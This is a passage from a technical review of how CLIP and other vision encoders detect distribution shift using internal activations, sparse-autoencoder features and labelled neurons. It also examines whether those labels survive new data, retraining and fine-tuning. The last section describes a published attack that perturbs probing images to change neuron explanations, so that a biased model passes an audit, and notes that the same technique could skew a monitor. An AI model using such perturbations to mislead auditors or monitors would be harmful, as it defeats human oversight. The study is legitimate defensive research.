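Two details suggest that the gain doesn't depend on what the layers represent. Randomly chosen layers performed about as well on average as those chosen by entropy, although their results varied more. Also, when an intermediate layer has the wrong number of channels for CLIP's projection, mainly in ResNets, Meza De la Jara and colleagues first pass its features through a random matrix. This destroys any alignment between the features and the words, so the score can't reflect how well the image matches "dog" or "car", yet RN50x4 still improved. Its earlier layers may respond differently to unfamiliar images in a way that changes the score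 whatever the class names are.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites a vector of activations using a few features from a large dictionary. The two studies below use a top-*k* SAE, which calculates an activation for every feature, keeps the *k* largest and sets the rest to zero. A second part of the network rebuilds the original vector from the remaining features. Researchers use SAEs in the hope that each feature will represent one concept, unlike a polysemantic neuron.

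Neither study uses CLIP. Karmacharya and colleagues train SAEs at four depths of two ImageNet classifiers, a ViT-B/16 and a ResNet-50. For the ViT, each SAE has 2,048 features, of which 128 are active in the earlier layers and 384 in the later ones. Their detector, SAID, stores the average feature activations of each class. For a new image, it calculates the cosine similarity between the image's activations and the stored averages for its predicted class in each layer, then averages over the layers.

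Suppose the average activations for "dog" in one layer are 4 for a fur feature, 3 for an ear feature and 0 for a wheel feature. An image with activations of 4, 2 and 0 has a similarity of 0.98 with this profile. An image of an unfamiliar object that is also classified as a dog, with activations of 4, 0 and 3, has a similarity of 0.64. A detector based on the fur feature alone couldn't distinguish the two images, because that feature's activation is 4 in both.

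On eight datasets with semantic shift, SAID with the ViT averaged an AUROC of 92.4% and an FPR95 of 26.4%. The best of the seven other detectors averaged 89.4% and 33.9%. But three of the datasets consist of handwritten digits, small pictures of clothing and chest X-rays, which look nothing like ImageNet photographs. On the other five, SAID's lead in AUROC shrinks from 3.0 to 1.4 points. With ResNet-50, its lead is 0.3 points over all eight datasets, and on the same five it falls slightly behind a detector that uses only the classifier's highest score.

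Oh, Shin and Kim (2026), in *Sparsity as a Key*, train a single SAE on the class token of an ImageNet ViT-B/16. It has 7,680 features, with 128 active for any image. For the predicted class, they take the 15% of features with the highest average activation and divide these averages by their sum. They do the same with the image's activations of these features, which gives two lists of shares, *Q* for the class and *P* for the image. The score is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between them:

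$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i P_i \log \frac{P_i}{Q_i}$$

The value is 0 when the shares are identical. It is 0.27 if the class has shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and an image has shares of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5.

The researchers chose this score after studying how shifted images get their predicted class. For example, iNaturalist images that the classifier labelled as plant pots activated the same features as real plant pots, but more weakly and with a flatter profile. The divergence detects the flatter profile, but weaker activation alone doesn't raise the score, because dividing by the sum removes differences in overall strength. Activations of 5, 3 and 2 have the same shares as activations of 1, 0.6 and 0.4.

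Both studies include the same five datasets of natural images and use the same kind of encoder, so their averages are roughly comparable. The comparison also includes two detectors that don't use an SAE, RMDS and MDS++. Both are based on the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's features lie from the class averages, relative to how much normal images vary. RMDS is an established variant, and MDS++ is a newer one that normalizes the features first.

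| Detector | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| RMDS, run by Karmacharya and colleagues | 87.5% | 43.8% |
| RMDS, run by Oh and colleagues | 87.6% | 43.4% |
| Divergence of SAE features (Oh and colleagues) | 87.3% | 41.0% |
| MDS++, run by Oh and colleagues | 88.7% | 39.5% |
| SAID | 88.9% | 38.8% |

The two results for RMDS are close, which suggests the set-ups are similar. Oh and colleagues report the best average FPR95 in their main comparison, but that comparison doesn't include MDS++, which does better on both measures. SAID leads MDS++ by less than a point. There is therefore only weak evidence that sparse features detect semantic shift better than ordinary activations.

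The scoring formula makes a larger difference. With the SAE unchanged, Oh and colleagues got an FPR95 of 41.0% with the divergence, 44.8% with Euclidean distance and 57.5% with cosine distance. But Karmacharya and colleagues found that cosine similarity worked best of the measures they tried. How well a detector performs with one formula is therefore not a reliable guide to how much information the features contain.

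Karmacharya and colleagues' ablations support the use of earlier layers. SAID's AUROC increased on every dataset when they added earlier layers to the last one. A detector based on the nearest training images also improved when it used ordinary activations from these layers, so the benefit doesn't require sparse features.

### When a change of appearance counts as a shift

Karmacharya and colleagues also tested covariate shift, using ImageNet classes in unfamiliar forms. ImageNet-C contains artificially corrupted photographs, ImageNet-R contains artistic renditions, and ImageNet-ES varies the surroundings and the camera. They report that SAID had the best average result with both encoders. The best layer depended on the type of shift, with earlier layers better for detecting ImageNet-C and the last layer best for ImageNet-R. This makes sense because noise and blur alter fine image details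 that a classifier must learn to ignore by its final layer.

Jiang and colleagues also used altered versions of ImageNet, but counted them as normal, so a good detector should accept a familiar object with a changed appearance and flag only new kinds of object. NegLabel stayed fairly accurate in this test, while MCM got much worse. Jiang and colleagues attribute the difference to the sum over all known classes in NegLabel's formula. If an unusual drawing of a husky matches "husky" and "malamute" equally well, MCM's score falls, but NegLabel counts both matches as evidence that the image is normal.

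A perfect detector in one of these tests would therefore fail the other. Which test is appropriate depends on what the user wants to detect. Someone worried about a dirty camera lens would want a blurred photo of a dog flagged, but someone who only wants to know whether a new species has appeared would not. An AUROC for "distribution shift" can't be interpreted without knowing whether the test counted images like the blurred dog as shifted.

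### Whether readable labels improve detection

These experiments show that internal activations contain useful information about shifted images. Whether labelling the activations with words makes the detector more accurate or helps a person understand its decision is a separate question.

Karmacharya and colleagues label each SAE feature by having GPT-5.5 describe the training images that activate it most. SAID's score doesn't use these labels, so changing them would not affect any AUROC or FPR95. Oh and colleagues don't label individual features, but they show that related classes have similar profiles. The profiles of Eskimo dogs and Siberian huskies, for example, have a cosine similarity of 0.94, compared with 0.03 for a Shih-Tzu and a passenger car. This is evidence that the profiles reflect meaning, but it doesn't show what any one feature represents.

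In a separate experiment, Karmacharya and colleagues tested their labels on 200 normal images, 200 with semantic shift and 200 with covariate shift. GPT-5.5 judged whether the labels of each image's most active features fitted the image. The labels fitted normal images more often than either kind of shifted image, and the gap was larger in later layers.

Some of this gap is built into the method. The SAE learned its dictionary from ImageNet, and a top-*k* SAE always activates the same number of features, whether or not any of them fits the image. Given a chest X-ray, it still selects 128 or 384 features that it learned from photographs of animals and household objects. Their labels are unlikely to fit the X-ray, so agreement can be poor even if the method detects nothing specific about the shift. Using GPT-5.5 both to write the labels and to judge them could also introduce shared errors,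 which human judges could help identify.

Poor agreement can alert a user that something is wrong, but the labels may not show what it is. The active features describe the known class that the image most resembles, so in the plant pot example their labels would probably mention pots even if the picture shows a wild plant. NegLabel may be more helpful here because its added words describe things outside the known classes. If a fern gets a low score because it matches "fern", the user can read that word without looking inside the model.

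NegLabel also comes closest to an ablation of the words themselves. Replacing its selected words with random ones raised FPR95 by about 9 points, so the choice of words affects detection. But these words describe possible contents of an image, not CLIP's internal components, and random selection can also pick words close to the known classes. None of the experiments on SAEs or intermediate layers measures detection after changing the labels while keeping the activations fixed.

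If a detector's score doesn't depend on its labels, an ablation of the labels would have to measure something other than detection accuracy. One could show two groups of people the same alarms, giving one group the correct labels and the other labels shuffled between features, and ask both what had changed. If the correct labels didn't lead to better answers, they would be of little use to someone monitoring the system, however accurate the alarms were.

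### Learned head weights and maps of defects

A related task is anomaly detection, where the anomaly is often a small defect in an otherwise normal object, such as a scratch on a metal part. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt found that CLIP's heads specialise in properties such as colour and texture. Jeong, Heo and colleagues (2025) used this finding to build an anomaly detector called HeadCLIP, which they describe in *Domain Adaptation of Attention Heads for Zero-shot Anomaly Detection*. HeadCLIP flags whole images and marks the unusual pixels, so it uses CLIP's internal parts for both detection and segmentation.

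HeadCLIP processes each image along two paths. One leaves CLIP's attention unchanged and compares the class token with a text vector for a damaged object. The other uses value-value attention, a form of self-self attention, and multiplies the output of each head by a learned weight, so training can strengthen some heads and weaken others. HeadCLIP compares each location on this path with text vectors for a normal and a damaged object, then sums the results from several layers into a map.

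HeadCLIP scores an image by combining the result for the whole image with the average of the highest values on the map. Using only the highest values makes small defects, such as scratches, easier to detect. If a scratch covers 10 of 1,000 pixels, and those pixels have a value of 0.9 while the rest have 0.1, the average over the whole map is 0.108, hardly more than for an undamaged object, but the average over the top 1% is 0.9.

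Jeong and colleagues learn the 304 head weights and about 5.7 million numbers in the text prompts from other datasets, in which people have marked the defects. They call their method zero-shot because none of the training images show the products or organs on which they test it. MCM and NegLabel involve no training on defects or shifted images.

Across 17 industrial and medical datasets, Jeong and colleagues report that HeadCLIP outperformed earlier methods by up to 4.9 points for marking pixels and 3.7 points for flagging images, on a combined measure of detection performance. The learned weights were similar for two industrial datasets, which suggests that the same heads are useful for different kinds of product. However, training sets the weights without using text descriptions of the heads. The results therefore support the idea that some heads matter more than others for a task, but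 don't show that someone could have found those heads by reading their descriptions.

### No benchmark results for labelled heads or neuron-head pairs

No one appears to have published a test that scores the contributions of labelled heads or neuron-head pairs on these OOD benchmarks. Bu and Gandelsman tracked two concepts in photographs of cars, which is a different task. The detectors described here use whole embeddings, whole layers, SAE features or trained head weights.

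A test on RN50x16 would be straightforward because NegLabel already has a baseline result for it. One could calculate the average contribution of each neuron-head pair for every ImageNet class, then score a new image by how closely its contributions match the averages for its predicted class. Since this method uses ImageNet's labelled training images, a fair comparison would also need a detector that applies the same procedure to the whole embedding. If the pairs did better, repeating the test with random mixtures of the neurons in each head would show whether the original neurons matter or whether any equally fine split of the embedding would work as well.

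Testing the labels as well would require a score that depends on them. For example, a language model could use only the pairs' labels to choose which pairs should be active for each class, and the detector would then use only those pairs. If this detector performed no better than one using the same number of random pairs with contributions of similar size, the labels would have added nothing to detection.

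## Whether explanations hold when the data, the model or the training run changes

Monitoring distribution shift requires component labels that stay correct on images unlike those used to produce the labels. Suppose a neuron-head pair labelled "dog" responds to photographs of dogs but not to drawings of them. If a stream of images moves from photographs to drawings, the pair will activate less often even though dogs are as common as before, so the monitor detects a shift but wrongly reports fewer dogs. If something else in the drawings activates the pair as often as dogs did in the photographs, the activation rate stays the same and the monitor misses the shift.

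A label can look right in testing and still fail like this. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) gives the example of a neuron that is active only on pets, and a test set of six images: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Recall is the share of the activating images that a label fits. Precision is the share of the images fitting the label that activate the neuron. IoU compares the two sets in the same way as it compares regions in segmentation. Three possible labels then score as follows:

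| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |

Recall can't distinguish "pet" from "animal", and precision can't distinguish "pet" from "dog". The paper proposes two sanity checks for such scores, the Missing Labels Test and the Extra Labels Test. According to the paper, passing both is necessary but not sufficient for a score to be reliable.

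Even IoU depends on which images are in the test set. If the test set had contained only the first three, the label "animal" would have scored 1 on every measure. The mistake would matter once images of bears and monkeys appeared, because the neuron would stay inactive and the monitor would show no rise in animals. A high Concept Consistency Score wouldn't rule out this mistake, since a list of words can be consistent and still too broad.

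Anyone who tracks a component under the label "dog" assumes that it pushes the embedding towards "dog" and that it does so when the image contains a dog. In CLIP-ResNet, the weights fix the direction of each neuron-head pair, so new images can invalidate only the second assumption. A head in CLIP-ViT can move the embedding in many directions, so new images can invalidate both. Changing the weights can invalidate both assumptions in either architecture.

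### The same components on new images

Gandelsman and colleagues repeated their ablations of second-order effects on ImageNet-R, a collection of artistic renditions, using layers 8 to 10 of ViT-B-32. They report that, as on ImageNet, each neuron matters for only a few images and a single direction per neuron preserves accuracy. They plot these results but don't give exact numbers in the text. They did not retest the word lists, so the experiment doesn't show whether a neuron labelled "yacht" responds to a painting of a yacht.

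The word lists are incomplete even for photographs. When Gandelsman and colleagues looked at the top 50 ImageNet images for a neuron instead of the top 10, they saw concepts that the first four words of its label didn't cover. If a concept that is rare in ImageNet is common in a new stream, the monitor would report it under the wrong word.

A study of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) comes closer to testing whether features keep their relation to the content of an image. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, trained SAEs on the final class embeddings of three image encoders. They then trained a linear classifier on the SAE features of ImageNet photographs and tested it, without retraining, on four other collections with ImageNet classes. ImageNet-V2 contains new photographs, ImageNet-Sketch contains pencil sketches,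 and ImageNet-A contains photographs chosen because classifiers get them wrong. The fourth is ImageNet-R. Each cell gives the accuracy of a classifier on the original embedding, followed by that of the classifier on SAE features:

| Test images | CLIP | DINOv2 | ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 79.7% → 81.9% | 83.2% → 83.8% | 80.1% → 78.3% |
| ImageNet-V2 | 70.2% → 72.5% | 75.0% → 75.5% | 68.6% → 66.4% |
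| ImageNet-Sketch | 53.5% → 53.8% | 62.2% → 63.4% | 28.8% → 25.4% |
| ImageNet-A | 42.1% → 39.6% | 58.2% → 61.8% | 5.0% → 2.6% |
| ImageNet-R | 57.5% → 55.8% | 75.2% → 66.3% | 27.3% → 23.2% |

Averaged over the four shifted collections, SAE features lowered accuracy for all three encoders, by 0.4 points for CLIP, 0.9 for DINOv2 and 3.0 for ResNet, although Olson and colleagues, whose main encoder is DINOv2, conclude that the features improve generalisation. For CLIP, they raised accuracy on ImageNet and on the similar photographs of ImageNet-V2, made little difference on sketches, and lowered accuracy on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R. Features learned from ImageNet photographs may respond less reliably to other kinds of image, or the SAE may discard information that matters more for those images. Either would be a problem for a monitor built on these features, although the experiment tests how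 the features relate to classes and not the words that describe them.

Experiments with controlled training data suggest why a component might stop responding to a familiar object in an unfamiliar style. For *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) trained small CLIP models on different mixtures of photographs, clip art, paintings, sketches and other styles. They then tested the models on classes left out of the training data in the test style. On sketches, a model trained almost entirely on photographs reached 19.5% accuracy. Adding other styles, but no sketches, raised this to 30.1%. By comparison, a model that had also seen sketches of the tested classes reached 44.3%.

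They then trained SAEs on the models' image embeddings and compared the most important features for the same class in different styles. For example, if the top five features for photographs of dogs and the top five for sketches of dogs have two in common, the overlap is 40%. Adding other styles to the training data raised the average overlap by 7.1 percentage points for clip art and 4.1 for sketches. So the models that generalised better also used more of the same features across styles.

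The exception was Quickdraw, a collection of rough doodles. One model correctly classified 50.7% of doodles from classes it had seen as doodles in training, but only 1.7% of doodles from other classes. Half of the training captions named the image's style. Kempf and colleagues suspected that this was the cause, so they trained another model on captions that never named the style. This moved the embeddings of doodles closer to those of other images, but accuracy on classes the model had not seen as doodles was still only 0.7%.

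To find out why, they identified the most important neurons for each class in each style by measuring how much each neuron affected the model's prediction. Doodles shared fewer of these neurons with other styles than the other styles shared with each other. The connections between the neurons were also less alike, with an average similarity of 0.218 for doodles compared with 0.268 for the other styles.

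This is a problem for anyone who selects "dog" neurons using photographs. The network can use different neurons to compute similar embeddings for two images, so the curve for the selected neurons could fall even if the similarity between the images and the word "dog" stayed the same. It is not known whether this happens in OpenAI's CLIP. Kempf and colleagues trained on roughly 0.5 to 10 million images, far fewer than OpenAI used, and OpenAI's collection probably included many more drawings.

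### Moving the image by one patch

A component's activity can be read as a map only if the component responds to what is visible at each location. Ro, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Beyond Semantics*, tested this for SAE features of the image tokens in the last layer of three CLIP-ViT models. They enlarged each image slightly and cut out two overlapping crops, offset by one patch horizontally and vertically. In ViT-B/16, which normally divides an image into 14 by 14 patches, the crops share 13 by 13 patches with identical pixels. The crops differ only in the positions of these patches and in a strip at the edge.

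A feature that responds to local content should be active on the same patches in both crops. To measure how far its activity moves, Ro and colleagues scale each activation map to sum to 1 and calculate the smallest average distance the activity would have to move to turn the first map into the second. The Contextual Dependency Score is this distance divided by the diagonal of the shared area, averaged over the five images that activate the feature most. For example, if all of a feature's activity moves by five patches, the score for that image is 5 ÷ 18.4, or 0.27.

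Most features had low scores, but each model also had a group with clearly higher ones. Ro and colleagues separated the groups with a threshold chosen for each model. For ViT-B/16 it was 0.14, which corresponds to an average movement of about 2.6 patches. They then trained a linear classifier on the image tokens to label pixels in ADE20K, a segmentation dataset, and repeated this after removing each group of features:

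| Model | Share of features with high scores | mIoU, all features | mIoU without high-score features | mIoU without low-score features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 29% | 25.9% | 26.0% | 11.7% |
| ViT-L/14 | 15% | 26.7% | 26.4% | 13.9% |
| ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels | 32% | 24.9% | 24.0% | 15.5% |

The features that change contribute almost nothing to segmentation. The comparison is somewhat uneven because the low-score group is more than twice as large as the other group in every model, so removing it deletes more information. But even removing up to a third of the features lowers segmentation performance by less than one point.

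A segmentation method that selects features by their labels alone could therefore include many with misleading maps. A feature labelled "dog" may be active on a patch of sky, because the high-score features respond mainly to the abnormal tokens that also disturb CLIP-ViT's attention maps. If a monitor only adds up activity over the whole image, movement within the image does no harm in itself, and some high-score features may even be useful. When Ro and colleagues removed the low-score group, the accuracy of a linear ImageNet classifier rose from 80.7% to 82.9% in the 336-pixel model but fell from 74.8% to 64.9% in ViT-B/16.

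The result for SAE features may not apply to heads or neurons, but the same study also measured the attention of the heads in the last layer. In ViT-B/16, the class token's attention to abnormal tokens moved by an average of 5.4 patches between the crops, and its attention to other tokens moved by 2.5. Maps of token contributions may move too, since the contributions include these attention weights. CLIP-ResNet may behave differently because its attention sink stays in one corner. The two-crop test would be easy to run on neuron-head pairs and would need no labelled pixels.

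### Training the sparse autoencoder again

Another weakness of a monitor that uses SAE features is that the features depend on the random weights from which SAE training starts. A different random seed produces a different set of features, so a team that retrains its monitor's SAE has to find, for example, the new feature that corresponds to the old one for "dog".

Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested how well such matches work (this Li did not write the RF-CLIP paper). The encoders were DINOv2 and SigLIP, so the results are only indirect evidence about CLIP. Li trained five SAEs in each of three settings and paired their features so that the matched directions were as similar as possible overall. The test removes a feature from one layer and records the change δ in the encoder's output, then does the same with its match, which gives a change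 δ′. The error, summed over many images, is

$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \|\delta' - \delta\|^2}{\sum \|\delta\|^2}$$

and a pair passes if this is at most 0.25. A match that changes the output in the right direction but by only half the right amount has an error of exactly 0.25.

| Encoder and layer | Features per SAE | Matched pairs that pass | Features that pass with all four other seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
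| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 12% | 8% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 41% | 33% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 70% | 58% |

No pair passed the interchangeability test when Li shuffled the matches between features, so the original passes aren't due to chance. But in SigLIP, the encoder most like CLIP, more than half of the matched features are not interchangeable. Allowing several new features to replace one old feature hardly changed the number of passes, so the failures don't occur simply because the new SAE splits a concept into parts.

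Similar directions are not enough, because matched features can be active in different places. Li also compares what two features add to the layer itself, where the error is

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

Here *c* is the cosine similarity of the two directions, *ρ* is the cosine similarity of their activations across image tokens, and *r* is the ratio of their overall strengths. Two equally strong features with *c* = 0.95 and *ρ* = 0.9 have an error of 0.29, which is above the limit although both similarities look high. Labeling by direction alone, as with matching pursuit, could give both features the same label. After retraining, the "dog" curve would then continue with a feature that responds to different images.

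Li also wanted to test whether features that pass keep their names, but the available object annotations covered too few features to tell. Neuron-head pairs don't depend on an SAE's random seed, because they are parts of CLIP itself and require no additional training. A newly trained CLIP would still have different neurons, so anyone switching to it would have to label them again.

### Fine-tuning CLIP

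Users often adapt CLIP to their own task by continuing to train it on labelled images. In *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026) measured how this fine-tuning affects SAE features. They trained an SAE on the image embeddings of the original ViT-B/16, then applied it unchanged to versions of the model fine-tuned on ImageNet.

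The table includes two ways of limiting the damage. WiSE-FT averages the weights of the original and fine-tuned models, and the L2 penalty discourages changes to the image embedding in any direction. Morelli and colleagues' method, SAE-FT, discourages changes that the SAE's features can't represent and penalises the activation of features that were inactive for the same image in the original model. Unexplained variance is the share of the variation in embeddings that the SAE does not reproduce, and feature overlap is the share of the original features that remain in use. The last column gives the average accuracy on ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R.

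| Model | Unexplained variance | Feature overlap | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy under shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 0.22 | 1.00 | 68.3% | 59.5% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 1.28 | 0.19 | 81.3% | 59.1% |
| WiSE-FT | 0.65 | 0.43 | 81.7% | 64.4% |
| L2 penalty | 0.23 | 0.67 | 82.8% | 64.5% |
| SAE-FT | 0.25 | 0.78 | 82.9% | 64.6% |

After ordinary fine-tuning, the SAE's error is 1.28, which is worse than the 1 it would get by always predicting the same vector. Morelli and colleagues also compared the models using centred kernel alignment, a similarity measure that ignores rotations. It fell from 1.00 to 0.40, so the embeddings had changed by more than a rotation. A monitor that kept using the old feature labels would produce meaningless curves, even though the model had become 13 points better at its task.

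The L2 penalty prevents most of this without using any features. SAE-FT preserves more features, but this is partly because its training directly penalises the use of new ones. Its accuracy is only 0.1 points higher, so the main reason to prefer it would be to keep interpreting the features afterwards.

After updating a model, users of a distribution-shift monitor would have to run the reference images through the new version, because the update can change how strongly the same image activates each feature. For one photograph of a pirate ship, the original model activated a feature for schooners most strongly and a feature for pirate ships second. Fine-tuning with SAE-FT reversed the order, which corrected the model's prediction. A monitor that compared activations from before and after the update would show a rise in pirate ships even if the images had stayed the same.

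Overlap also can't show whether a feature still has the same effect, only that it is still in use. Ablating features before and after fine-tuning could test this. Ro and colleagues mention an earlier method, PatchSAE, which removes SAE features to measure their influence on classification.

Morelli and colleagues did not study heads or neurons, so their result is only a reason for caution about those. For CLIP-ResNet, part of the check requires no images. One can calculate each neuron-head pair's direction from the weights before and after fine-tuning, then take the cosine similarity between the two directions. If the similarity is low, the pair needs a new label. The old label may be wrong even if the similarity is high, because earlier layers may have changed what activates the neuron.

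### Altering the images behind the labels

Labels can also change when the network stays the same. Many labelling methods run a set of probing images through the network and describe a neuron by what activates it. Srivastava, Oikarinen and Weng (2023), in *Corrupting Neuron Explanations of Deep Visual Features*, tested how small changes to these images affect the labels from two methods, Network Dissection and MILAN. Network Dissection compares the places where a neuron is most active with masks of known concepts and picks the concept with the highest IoU. MILAN generates a description from the images that activate the neuron most.

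Adding random noise to the images changed the labels of up to 28% of neurons in the deeper layers of VGG16, a convolutional network trained to recognise scenes. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.02 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, or about five of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary digital image. One likely reason is that the labelling method picks the best of many concepts, so its choice can change when two scores are nearly equal. If "bus" has an intersection over union (IoU) of 0.061 and "van" has 0.060, a tiny disturbance is enough to switch the label. A monitor could tolerate a switch between such similar concepts, but not one from "bus" to "bed".

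Srivastava and colleagues produced exactly that change on purpose. For a neuron labelled with one concept, they searched for a small change *δ* to each probing image *x* that minimises

$$a_{\text{old}}(x+\delta) - a_{\text{new}}(x+\delta), \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

where $a_{\text{old}}$ and $a_{\text{new}}$ are the neuron's average activations on the pixels that show the old concept and the desired new one. The limit *ε* on the change to any pixel keeps the alteration invisible to people. Altering fewer than 10% of the probing images was enough to change the labels of more than 80% of neurons. Srivastava and colleagues warn that the developer of a biased model could give an auditor such images, so that a neuron responding to skin colour would receive a harmless label.

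They did not test CLIP, but the labels of CLIP-ViT's heads and neurons depend on a set of images, so altering those images could in principle change the labels. The word list for a neuron-head pair in CLIP-ResNet should be much harder to manipulate, because the weights fix the pair's direction except for its sign.

That protects the label but not the monitor, because the attack changes a neuron's activations, which are what the monitor measures. Someone who can alter the incoming images could use the same technique to raise or lower the curve for "yellow" without changing the colour of any car.
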